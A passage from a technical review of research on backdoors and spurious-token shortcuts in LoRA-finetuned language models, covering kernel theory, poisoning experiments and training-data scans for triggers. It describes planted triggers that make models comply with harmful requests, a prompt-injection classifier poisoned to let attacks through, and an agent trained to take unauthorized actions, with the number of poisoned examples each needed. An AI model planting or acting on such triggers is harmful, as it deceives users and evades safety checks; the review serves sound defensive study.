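| arctic-embed-xs, LoRA | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 |
| arctic-embed-xs, DoRA | 14.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 6.18 |
| arctic-embed-l, LoRA | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.32 | 4.02 |
| arctic-embed-l, DoRA | 6.32 | 4.46 | 4.03 | 3.81 |

DoRA had a smaller gap than LoRA at every rank on IMDB. Across all four datasets, its gap was smaller in 20 of 32 comparisons, larger in eight and equal in four. With one date per review, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the two methods differed by at most 0.13 points for arctic-embed-l at ranks 16 to 64.

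DoRA's extra magnitude weights may simply help the model learn the task faster, which would narrow the gap even if the model still followed every date. Mateos Salles concludes more cautiously that switching to DoRA does not remove the problem.

### The kernel argument

Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full finetuning but is more easily damaged by randomly wrong labels, which they call untargeted poisoning. They define robustness during training by how little poisoned data changes the updates to the model's weights. Because those updates depend on every step of training, the researchers replace them with a simpler quantity, the neural tangent kernel:

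K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′).

F(x) is the model's output for a text x, and ∇F(x) lists how much a small change in each trained weight would change that output. After a small training step on another text x′, the output for x changes in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). If the kernel is zero, training on one text doesn't change the output for the other.

Consider one layer that receives the vectors h and h′ for the two texts. Under full finetuning, the layer's own weights contribute h · h′ to the kernel. Under LoRA, the layer adds BAh to its output. B starts at zero, so A has no gradient at first, and the gradient for each row of B is Ah. The contribution is therefore (Ah) · (Ah′), or hᵀAᵀAh′. If everything before this layer is the same under both methods, then

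K_LoRA = K_full + hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. LoRA would match full finetuning if AᵀA equalled I, and Liang and colleagues conclude that this happens in a very wide network when A has full rank and a suitable starting variance.

The effect of the correction depends on the eigenvalues of AᵀA − I, the factors by which this matrix stretches or reverses certain directions. Suppose A has r rows and n columns, and its starting values have variance σ². The paper's theorem lists r eigenvalues of nσ² and the rest as zero, but its proof shows that these are the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Subtracting I lowers each by 1, so AᵀA − I has r eigenvalues of about nσ² − 1 and n − r eigenvalues of −1.

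Common LoRA software sets σ² to 1/(3n). For a layer with n = 1,024 and rank 8, the correction then has eight eigenvalues near −2/3 and 1,016 equal to −1. All are negative, so the correction can only lower K(x, x), the kernel of a text with itself. The misprint therefore doesn't change the theorem's conclusion, although the eigenvalues the theorem lists would imply the opposite.

More seriously, the formula omits the constant α/r by which LoRA multiplies its correction. This factor enters the kernel twice, once for each text. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues used rank 8 and α = 16, which makes α/r equal to 2 and multiplies AᵀA by 4. Its eight nonzero eigenvalues rise from about 1/3 to 4/3, and subtracting 1 leaves +1/3. With these settings, LoRA therefore raises the kernel in eight directions and lowers it in the rest. For most inputs the total is still far lower than under full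 finetuning, but the theorem's general ordering no longer holds.

### From the kernel to information measures

Liang and colleagues next use K(x, x) to calculate the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. They summarize its eigenvalues λ with two measures. One, "information bits", is half the logarithm of the product of the positive eigenvalues. The other is the Rényi entropy,

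H_α = log(Σ λ^α)/(1 − α),

where this α is a parameter of the entropy and has nothing to do with LoRA's scaling constant. They argue that both measures are lower for LoRA, and that training therefore takes place on a smoother, simpler surface. A simpler surface would leave fewer ways to fit a hidden trigger, but it would also make the model less able to fit the correct labels when some of the others are wrong.

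The mathematics only partly supports this ordering. The proof compares sums of eigenvalues, but the definition of information bits uses a sum of their logarithms. Smaller eigenvalues give a smaller entropy when α is below 1 but a larger one when α is above 1, because the divisor 1 − α is then negative.

### Does a smaller kernel mean more robustness?

Liang and colleagues treat a large kernel value between a clean text and its poisoned version as a sign of low robustness. This makes sense for wrong labels, because if a mislabelled copy of a review has a similar gradient to the original, training on the copy pushes the prediction for the original in the wrong direction.

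With a backdoor, however, a small kernel between the clean and triggered versions of a text helps the attacker, because the model can then learn the trigger without disturbing its clean behaviour. Liang and colleagues recognize this difference and give a second argument based on the angle between gradients. LoRA confines the gradients to fewer directions, so clean and triggered texts are less able to affect the model independently.

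The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions, as a layer with two inputs shows. Suppose a clean text gives h = (1, 0) and a triggered one gives h′ = (0, 1). Under full finetuning, each text has a kernel of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. With a rank-1 adapter where A = (0.5, 0.5), each text's kernel with itself falls to 0.25, as the theorem predicts, but the kernel between the two texts rises from 0 to 0.25. The theorem covers only a text paired with itself, so it doesn't determine whether LoRA makes clean and poisoned texts affect each other more or less.

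The angle argument works in this example because both gradients point the same way, so an attacker couldn't change one output without changing the other. In higher dimensions, a random A preserves the angle between two vectors on average, with random errors that grow as the rank falls. A low rank can therefore make clean and triggered texts harder to distinguish, but it doesn't bring every pair of gradients closer in direction.

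The kernel analysis also assumes an infinitely wide network, in which the kernel stays constant during training. In a real adapter, A starts to change as soon as B is no longer zero. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be why the starting variance of A hardly affected robustness to wrong labels, contrary to their prediction. They defend the approximation by citing earlier evidence that finetuned language models behave much as the infinite-width theory describes.

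The assumption that only one layer differs is less of a concern. An appendix extends the argument to adapters in every layer, where each layer's correction adds to the one passed up from the layers below. If all the corrections are negative, their total is too, although the last lines of the proof have the sign reversed. Adding layers doesn't solve the problem with α/r.

### Backdoor experiments

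The experimental evidence for LoRA's resistance is stronger than the theory. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks, with batches of eight texts and at most 10,000 steps, and repeated each experiment five times. They poisoned the training data as in their tests of rank, then measured accuracy on test texts with the trigger. LoRA beat full finetuning by up to 30% on datasets such as SST-2 and QQP, a set of question pairs. The two methods were about equal on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Both stayed accurate on texts without the trigger.

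LoRA did worse than full finetuning when labels were randomly flipped. The difference was small on SST-2 but larger on QQP and on QNLI, a set of questions paired with possible answers, and it grew with the share of flipped labels.

Liang and colleagues also tried four other backdoor attacks. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their accuracy and recall figures, assuming that the two labels are equally common:

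| Attack | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, LoRA | Class 0 labelled 1, full | Class 0 labelled 1, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.9% | 89.1% | 33% | 18% |
| Correctly labelled poison | 91.8% | 92.4% | 11% | 11% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% | 97% | 94% |
| Trigger in the writing style | 75.3% | 85.5% | 48% | 27% |

LoRA had the advantage over full finetuning with several triggers and with a trigger in the writing style. Both methods failed almost completely against the trigger in the instruction. The correctly labelled poison is closest to SSTI, because the text and the trigger indicate the same label during training. It barely affected either model, and their accuracies differed by only 0.6 points. LoRA therefore showed no clear advantage on the kind of data that accidental spurious tokens produce.

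In a test on generated text, Liang and colleagues finetuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on data that was 2% poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Three kinds of attack succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time after full finetuning, compared with 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% with LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two prompts. LoRA was more resistant to all three attacks, but this would be of little practical use because more than four in five attempts still succeeded.

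The initial variance of A had some of the predicted effect on backdoors. With one initialization method and 0.15% of the training data poisoned, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.5% as the variance scale increased from 0.33 to 2, but the standard deviation at the larger scale was 6.4 points. With another method, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the LoRA models were just slower to learn the trigger, as Lelle's rank-8 adapters may have been. Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rates so that both methods performed well on the clean task, but two models with the same clean accuracy can differ in how well they have learned a rare trigger. Recording attack success throughout training would show whether LoRA resists a trigger permanently or only takes longer to learn it.

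### Backdoors already in the base model

LoRA does clearly worse than full finetuning when the backdoor is already in the base model. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA through full finetuning. They then finetuned the poisoned models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would, and tested whether the triggers still worked.

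The triggers were the rare string "mn", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, and a particular sentence structure. In one setting, the attacker planted the backdoor using IMDB, because the user's dataset, SST-2, was not available. In the other, the attacker had SST-2 as well. These are the attack success rates after clean finetuning on SST-2:

| Model and trigger | IMDB poison, full | IMDB poison, LoRA | SST-2 poison, full | SST-2 poison, LoRA |
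|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 77.3% | 99.2% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 44.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 27.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
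| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 89.8% | 65.6% | 99.2% |

The backdoor survived LoRA more often than full finetuning in all 18 comparisons. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger did not reveal the backdoor. For example, after LoRA, the LLaMA model with the word trigger from IMDB scored 95.9% on ordinary reviews, almost the same as an unpoisoned model's 96.0%, but the trigger worked every time.

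But full finetuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove the trigger either, so a developer who doesn't trust a base model can't depend on it to make the model safe. When the attacker had used SST-2, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked 99.7% of the time after full finetuning. On CoLA, the word and sentence triggers both still worked between 98% and 100% of the time in all three models.

Other PEFT methods also left the triggers in place. Zhao and colleagues tested prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the input, and two versions of P-tuning, a related method. With RoBERTa and the IMDB poison, average attack success was 90.4% for the first version of P-tuning and 58.8% for the second, which trains more weights. The learning rate also affected how well the backdoor survived, while other settings made little difference. Both results suggest that the backdoor's survival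 depends on how much finetuning changes the model.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, the main later test, copies its results for LoRA and full finetuning from Zhao and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm the comparison between them. It does add new runs with DoRA on three datasets. Whatever advantage DoRA has on inserted dates, it seldom erased an inherited backdoor in these runs. The backdoor still worked more than 94% of the time in 15 of 18 cases, and between 56% and 66% of the time in the other three, all with the word trigger. These are the best of several runs, so typical results may be worse.

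### Why clean finetuning leaves a backdoor in place

Clean training data contains no triggers, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to ignore them. Full finetuning can still damage a backdoor by accident, because it changes the weights that respond to the trigger, which also process ordinary text. LoRA leaves those weights frozen in W₀, so removing the adapter restores the original poisoned model.

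An adapter can therefore suppress a backdoor only by adding something to it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* considers a linear classifier in which the base weights push a triggered text towards the attacker's label and the adapter pushes it towards the correct one. The size of each push depends on the largest singular value of the matrix, the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. The adapter wins if the constant s that multiplies its update is greater than

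s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and the update. The number ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, after subtracting any effect the trigger has on the update.

The proof has a small error. It assumes a minimum backdoor strength, ρ_bd, but needs a maximum to show that the adapter outweighs the backdoor. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, corrects this and gives a safe threshold for s of σ_pre/(ρ_eff σ_Δ). If the base matrix's largest singular value (σ_pre) is 20 times that of the update (σ_Δ) and ρ_eff is 0.5, an s above 40 guarantees that the model predicts the correct label. The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa used s = 2.

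Measurements support this explanation. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of the LoRA updates were far below those of the base weights in every layer examined. When s was increased after training a LLaMA model, attack success stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. Clean accuracy also fell at s = 128, so scaling up an ordinary adapter is a crude way to remove a backdoor.

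*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* also proposes that the updates are weak because the poisoned model can already do most of the task. Before any clean finetuning, the poisoned BERT and RoBERTa models classified 76% to 81% of SST-2 correctly, so LoRA had little left to learn. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the word and sentence triggers still worked every time in LLaMA, which had to learn almost the entire task. Its accuracy started at 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing, and reached about 96% with LoRA.

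### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA's resistance to new triggers and its failure to remove old ones may have the same cause. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found that, on programming and mathematics, LoRA usually learned less than full finetuning but lost less of what the base model could already do. A method that changes the model's behavior less would tend to pick up fewer triggers from poisoned training data and leave more existing ones in a poisoned base model. How much less LoRA learns depends on the rank, the learning rate and the length of training, which would help explain why comparisons with unmatched settings disagree.

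LoRA doesn't always preserve the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it often adds "intruder dimensions" to a weight matrix, which are directions with large singular values that resemble none of the main directions in the original matrix. Full finetuning rarely produces them. The researchers linked them to forgetting, particularly when a model learns several tasks in a row. An adapter might store a spurious token in an intruder dimension, but the SSTI experiments did not look for one. The two findings are compatible, since an update can add a new direction and still be too weak to override a trigger.

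Fairness research shows a similar difference between inherited and newly learned behaviour. Das and colleagues (2024) found that low-rank finetuning could preserve a base model's biases and toxic behaviour even when the training was meant to reduce them, much as it preserves backdoors. Ding and colleagues (2024) compared how well finetuned models served different groups of people and found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair than full finetuning.

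## Planted triggers in adapters and in generated text

A shared adapter can carry a backdoor even when the base model is clean. Liu and colleagues found that such a backdoor could persist after they merged the infected adapter with a clean one.

### Attack success and the number of poisoned examples

Lelle measured how much poisoned data such a backdoor takes. The Qwen 2.5 1.5B prompt classifier learned from 546 ordinary examples plus up to 50 poisoned ones, in which the trigger was a short citation. The original of each poisoned prompt stayed in the training set with its correct label, so only the citation distinguished the two texts. For testing, Lelle put the same citation in front of 60 new attack prompts and counted a success whenever the classifier failed to answer INJECTION. Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7B version of the model:

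| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B | Clean accuracy, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 96.6% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 97.4% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |

The 1.5B results for 15 and 20 examples and the 7B results for 3 to 15 examples are averages over three random seeds. The results for the other poisoned adapters come from single runs.

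Twenty-five poisoned examples make up 4.4% of the enlarged training set. The adapter trained on this set classified 111 of the 116 ordinary test prompts correctly, as many as the unpoisoned adapter, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice the poisoning.

Without poisoning, the citation made the classifier more likely to predict INJECTION. The unpoisoned adapter missed five of the 60 attack prompts when they had no citation but only one when they did. The poisoned examples therefore had to reverse an existing tendency, which may partly explain why ten of them seemed to have no effect. A prediction changes only when BENIGN becomes more probable than INJECTION, so the citation's influence could have been growing before it changed any predictions.

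With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate varied widely between seeds (standard deviations of up to 22 percentage points). Lelle concludes that some attack prompts are much more effective as poison than others. But each seed set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data as well as the choice of attack prompts, so the experiment can't show which of the three caused the variation.

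The 7B model learned the trigger from fewer examples than the smaller model, so a larger base model gave no protection. With five examples, the trigger's success rate was 3%, 15% and 58% for the three seeds. The average rose above 90% with 15 examples, while the smaller model needed 23. Lelle used the same rank, learning rate and number of steps for both models, so the larger one may have learned faster at those settings, which is consistent with its higher clean accuracy.

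### What the adapter learns to respond to

The citation began with "per" and named a section of one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards. To find out which part of it mattered, Lelle tried 42 different prefixes on the attack prompts. Some cited other RFCs. Others cited ISO standards, OWASP security guidelines or entries in CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The table gives the average attack success for several groups of prefixes. The last column comes from Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, and averages the two of its three adapters that learned the trigger well:

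| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 24% |
| Another RFC, no section number | 81% | 90% | 25% |
| Other technical standards, with a section number | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Other technical standards, no section number | 16% | 18% | 57% |
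| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 5% | 47% |
| Unrelated rare words | 3% | 3% | 21% |

The Qwen adapter responded to almost any RFC reference, even without the section number. The same sentence structure with a different standard seldom triggered it. With 50 poisoned examples, the trigger also worked in lower case and in capitals, so the adapter was responding to something broader than one exact token.

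The Llama adapters had instead learned to respond to a lower-case "per" at the start of the prefix. Prefixes that began this way succeeded 96% and 89% of the time in the two adapters, while other prefixes succeeded 10% and 6% of the time. Even a string of rare words starting with "perfunctory" worked in 90% and 85% of cases, because Llama's tokenizer splits that word into pieces and the first is "per". The training citation written in capitals almost never worked. The group averages for Llama therefore mostly reflect how many prefixes in each group started with "per".

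The training data could not have determined which part of the citation the model learned to use. Every poisoned example contained the whole phrase, so any word in it that was absent from the ordinary prompts predicted BENIGN perfectly. Such words are equally good shortcuts by the entropy measure, so the choice must depend on the base model. Lelle suggests that the tokenizer or each word's frequency in pretraining may influence it, but tested neither explanation.

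Lelle also compared Qwen adapters trained on different numbers of poisoned examples. With 20, the original citation worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. Lelle suggests that a model first memorizes the phrase and then reduces it to the most useful token. But these were separate adapters, each tested at the end of training. Testing one adapter repeatedly during training would show whether it goes through those two stages.

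A second trigger, about twice as long as the first, claimed authorization in mostly common English words and produced a narrower response. With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 67% to 90% of the time, depending on the seed, and the adapters ignored RFC citations. In one adapter, the original phrase worked 82% of the time. Changing the verb or the final code word lowered this only to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%.

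Lelle concludes that, without a rare word to rely on, the model learned a combination of several words. But each variant changed either one word or the capitalization, so the adapter might instead depend on a single word that all of them kept. Testing the words one at a time would distinguish the two explanations.

### Locating the behaviour inside the model

Each layer of these models combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately. To find out which part the backdoor used, Lelle ran a clean and a poisoned adapter on the same 30 attack prompts with the trigger. During the poisoned run, Lelle replaced the output of one matrix in four neighbouring layers with the values from the clean run. If the trigger stops working after this replacement, the backdoor must depend on that matrix's output in those layers.

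Before any replacement, the trigger worked on 22 of the 30 prompts (73%). Replacing the output of down_proj, the MLP's last matrix, in layers 18 to 21 of 28 reduced this to 1 prompt (3%). Replacing the output of gate_proj, an earlier MLP matrix, in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to 3 prompts (10%). Replacing the output of v_proj, an attention matrix, reduced it only to 14 prompts (47%), even in the most effective group of four layers.

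These results support the conclusion that the backdoor depends on the MLPs in the middle and later layers, but they are weaker evidence about the individual matrices. Replacing the output of down_proj should have a larger effect than replacing that of gate_proj regardless of where the backdoor is stored, because down_proj outputs everything the MLP contributes to a layer, while gate_proj supplies only one of the values used to compute it. The comparison with attention is similarly uneven, because v_proj produces only part of attention's contribution. Replacing v_proj's output still stopped the trigger on up to eight prompts, although Lelle describes that pathway as uninvolved.

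The starting rate is also puzzling, because the poisoned adapter let through all 60 attack prompts in the main test but only 22 of 30 here. Lelle attributes the difference partly to the smaller sample. But if the 30 prompts came from those 60, a smaller sample cannot explain why any were blocked, so something else about the test must have changed. The experiment compared only one pair of adapters.

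Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result by deleting parts of a finished adapter. They had trained a mathematics adapter on Llama-2-7B to mention one company when asked about another, and it did so in 92.5% of its answers. Removing the adapter's MLP part lowered the rate to 35%, while the model's score on mathematics questions stayed about the same. Removing any one of the attention matrices left the rate at 75% or higher.

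The MLP part may simply be larger. If it covered all three MLP matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, it held about 58% of the adapter's weights, and each attention matrix held about 10%. For a second backdoor, which made the model write negatively about a politician, removing the value matrix of attention had almost as much effect as removing the MLP part. Answers scored 32 out of 100 for positivity with the full adapter, 63 without the value matrix, 69 without the MLP part, and 76 with a clean adapter.

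Lelle's result is compatible with the attention heads that Eshuijs and colleagues identified in GPT-2, because a trigger near the start of a prompt can affect the answer only through attention.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Lelle's clean training set always had 546 examples, so adding poisoned examples raised both their number and their share of the data. More clean data would make the attack harder if its success depends on the share, because ten times as much clean data would then require ten times as much poison. It would give little protection if success depends on the number.

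Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separately varied the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

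They found the same pattern in finetuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

attack success = 0.86 × n^(−q), with q = 0.86^β,

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, q approaches zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. According to the formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Their share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Other formulas might fit equally well, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, but any good fit would have to show the same weak dependence on n.

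GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result on a harmless behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The simple classifier with one weight per word shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data. Only texts that contain the trigger change the trigger's weight, so adding clean texts does not affect it. In a language model, however, clean training can gradually weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of finetuning, attack success fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant when they are spread throughout the data.

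The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at one learning rate and 90 at a rate 16 times lower. Counts from different studies are also hard to compare because some training runs repeat the data. Souly and colleagues went through their finetuning data once. Lelle's 200 steps, at 16 examples each, covered the 571 examples more than five times, so the model saw the 25 poisoned ones about 140 times. With the number of steps fixed, adding clean data would have reduced those repetitions, so the poisoned share of the data would have mattered.

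*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) provides evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights learned to begin their reply to a harmful request with "Sure" when a trigger was present. The rate of such replies rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, and the trend was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

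More complicated behaviour can take far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a tool-using model to take an unauthorized action when a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the behaviour reliably, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

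The share of poisoned examples still affected how closely the behaviour was tied to the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, 20 of the 27 models that learned the behaviour also showed it on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with five of 36 otherwise.

This threshold may help explain a failed replication in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments. The researchers could not effectively plant a backdoor with LoRA in tool-using models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and switched to full finetuning. Their datasets contained at most 156 poisoned examples, far fewer than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues found necessary for a different task. LoRA may have been more resistant to the backdoor than full finetuning, or may have needed other settings.

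*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that a trigger planted during pretraining worked less often when less of the data was poisoned. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after later training, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4%. If the corpus stayed the same size, a lower rate also meant fewer poisoned documents, so the drop could be due to either the rate or the number of documents. Each rate had only one run.

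### From labels to generated text

In generated text, a trigger can affect the first few tokens of an answer without controlling the rest. Even when the models in *The 'Sure' Trap* nearly always began with "Sure", they went on to give harmful content only 60% to 80% of the time. We therefore can't use Lelle's results to predict how many examples it would take to control a whole answer, or whether a fragment of the trigger would be enough.

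Souly and colleagues found a more precise response to the trigger than Lelle did. One of their Llama models, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. When a request contained a similar-looking phrase instead, the model behaved normally 93% of the time. The trigger, the task and the base model all differ from Lelle's, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

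Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, set LoRA a much stricter task. They trained Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 programming examples. One fifth of these were copies of the same prompt and response, and the response contained a random string. The trigger was the complete prompt, not a token inserted into other prompts. The table gives the number of characters that the model reproduced correctly:

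| Length of the string | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 32 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 24 |

This is much harder to learn than a label. A random string of 100 letters and digits contains almost 600 bits of information, while a choice between INJECTION and BENIGN contains at most one. Higher-rank adapters generally reproduced more, but the rank-16 adapter failed on the shortest string, which the rank-8 adapter had learned, so rank evidently wasn't the only limit. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate one tenth of Lelle's, so some of these adapters may not have finished learning.

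They suggest that the longer strings could still appear if the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, but their own figures make this very unlikely. For the 1,000-character string at rank 64, the perplexity was 1.12, so the model gave each correct token a probability of about 1/1.12, or 89%, on average. If the response had 500 tokens, the chance of getting all of them right would be 1.12⁻⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁴.

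Accidental patterns in generated text are harder to study because they can appear in the answers as well as the prompts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of finetuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to write a given answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in a pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on single answers marked as good or bad.

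The researchers put an irrelevant pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data, then measured accuracy on a broader range of questions. The table shows how average accuracy changed between the two levels:

| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: good answers contain a certain common word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a passage: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
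| Questions about a passage: the answer is late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage: good answers are all "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Mathematics: good answers contain a certain common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: answers are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

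The patterns involving words and dates hardly changed accuracy, but the models may still have learned them, since an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be correct. Counting how often the models added dates would have shown whether they had learned to add them.

SFT lost the most accuracy when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". A model trained to copy such answers will tend to repeat them, whatever the question. SFT also lost 12 points when the answers always came late in the passage, while DPO and KTO barely changed. These differences may be largely due to the training settings rather than the methods themselves. SFT went through the data three times, compared with once for DPO and KTO, and its learning rate was four to seven times higher, so it had more opportunity to learn the patterns.

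These experiments also differ from SSTI in that most of the patterns were in the answers, so no token in the prompt could steer the model. Shuieh and colleagues list no LoRA settings either. A closer equivalent of SSTI could, for example, insert dates into prompts whose correct answers are short, finetune the model with LoRA, and test whether adding a date to other prompts shortens their answers.

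## Detecting spurious tokens and triggers

A defender's choice of detection methods depends on what they have access to. A developer who finetunes a model has the training data and can count how often each word appears with each label. Anyone who can run the finished model can test suspicious words on it. A site that hosts adapters may have only the files, and too many to run each one on a range of inputs.

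### Scanning the training data

The entropy of the label given a token leads directly to a scan. For each token, count the labels of the training examples that contain it, compute the entropy from those counts, and sort the tokens from lowest to highest. The scan needs a minimum count to exclude rare words that match one label by chance. For neutral words in a dataset with two equally common labels, such coincidences soon become unlikely as the count rises:

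| Examples that contain the word | Chance that all have the same label | Expected number among 10,000 such words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 20 |
| 15 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.02 |

The cutoff of 50 that Mateos Salles and colleagues used for their charts is therefore higher than needed to exclude coincidences. It would also miss the RFC trigger that Lelle planted in the 1.5B model with 25 poisoned examples. A cutoff of 20 would list that trigger with almost no coincidences. Triggers in the 7B model are harder to detect because ten examples were enough for most attacks to succeed. With a cutoff of ten, someone would have to check about 20 harmless words for every 10,000 words this rare.

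The scan also needs an entropy threshold above zero, since a token can act as a shortcut even if it sometimes appears in the other class. An actor's name that appears in 20 reviews of one class and five of the other has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that names with roughly this distribution still affected GPT-2. But a word of praise has the same entropy if 80% of the reviews that contain it are positive, so a scan with a threshold high enough to include the name will also list many legitimate opinion words.

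The scan can miss tokens that vary, such as a different date in each marked review. Replacing every digit with the same placeholder before counting works for dates, because they all become the same string. Country names have no such common format. If someone inserts random countries into 6,250 positive reviews, each of 190 countries gets about 33 new mentions. A country that 300 ordinary reviews already mention, half of them positive, would still have an entropy of 0.99 bits.

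Phrases made of common words cause a similar problem, because each word also appears in ordinary examples. A scan can count pairs of neighbouring words instead, but there are far more distinct pairs than words, so more of them will match a label by chance. Counting pairs would also miss a trigger that is a sentence structure or writing style.

The developer can then test the remaining candidates on the finetuned model by inserting each one into examples of the opposite class. Monitoring the training loss can't replace these checks. Mateos Salles plotted it for four combinations of model and dataset with injected dates, and training looked normal in all four.

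### Attention entropy

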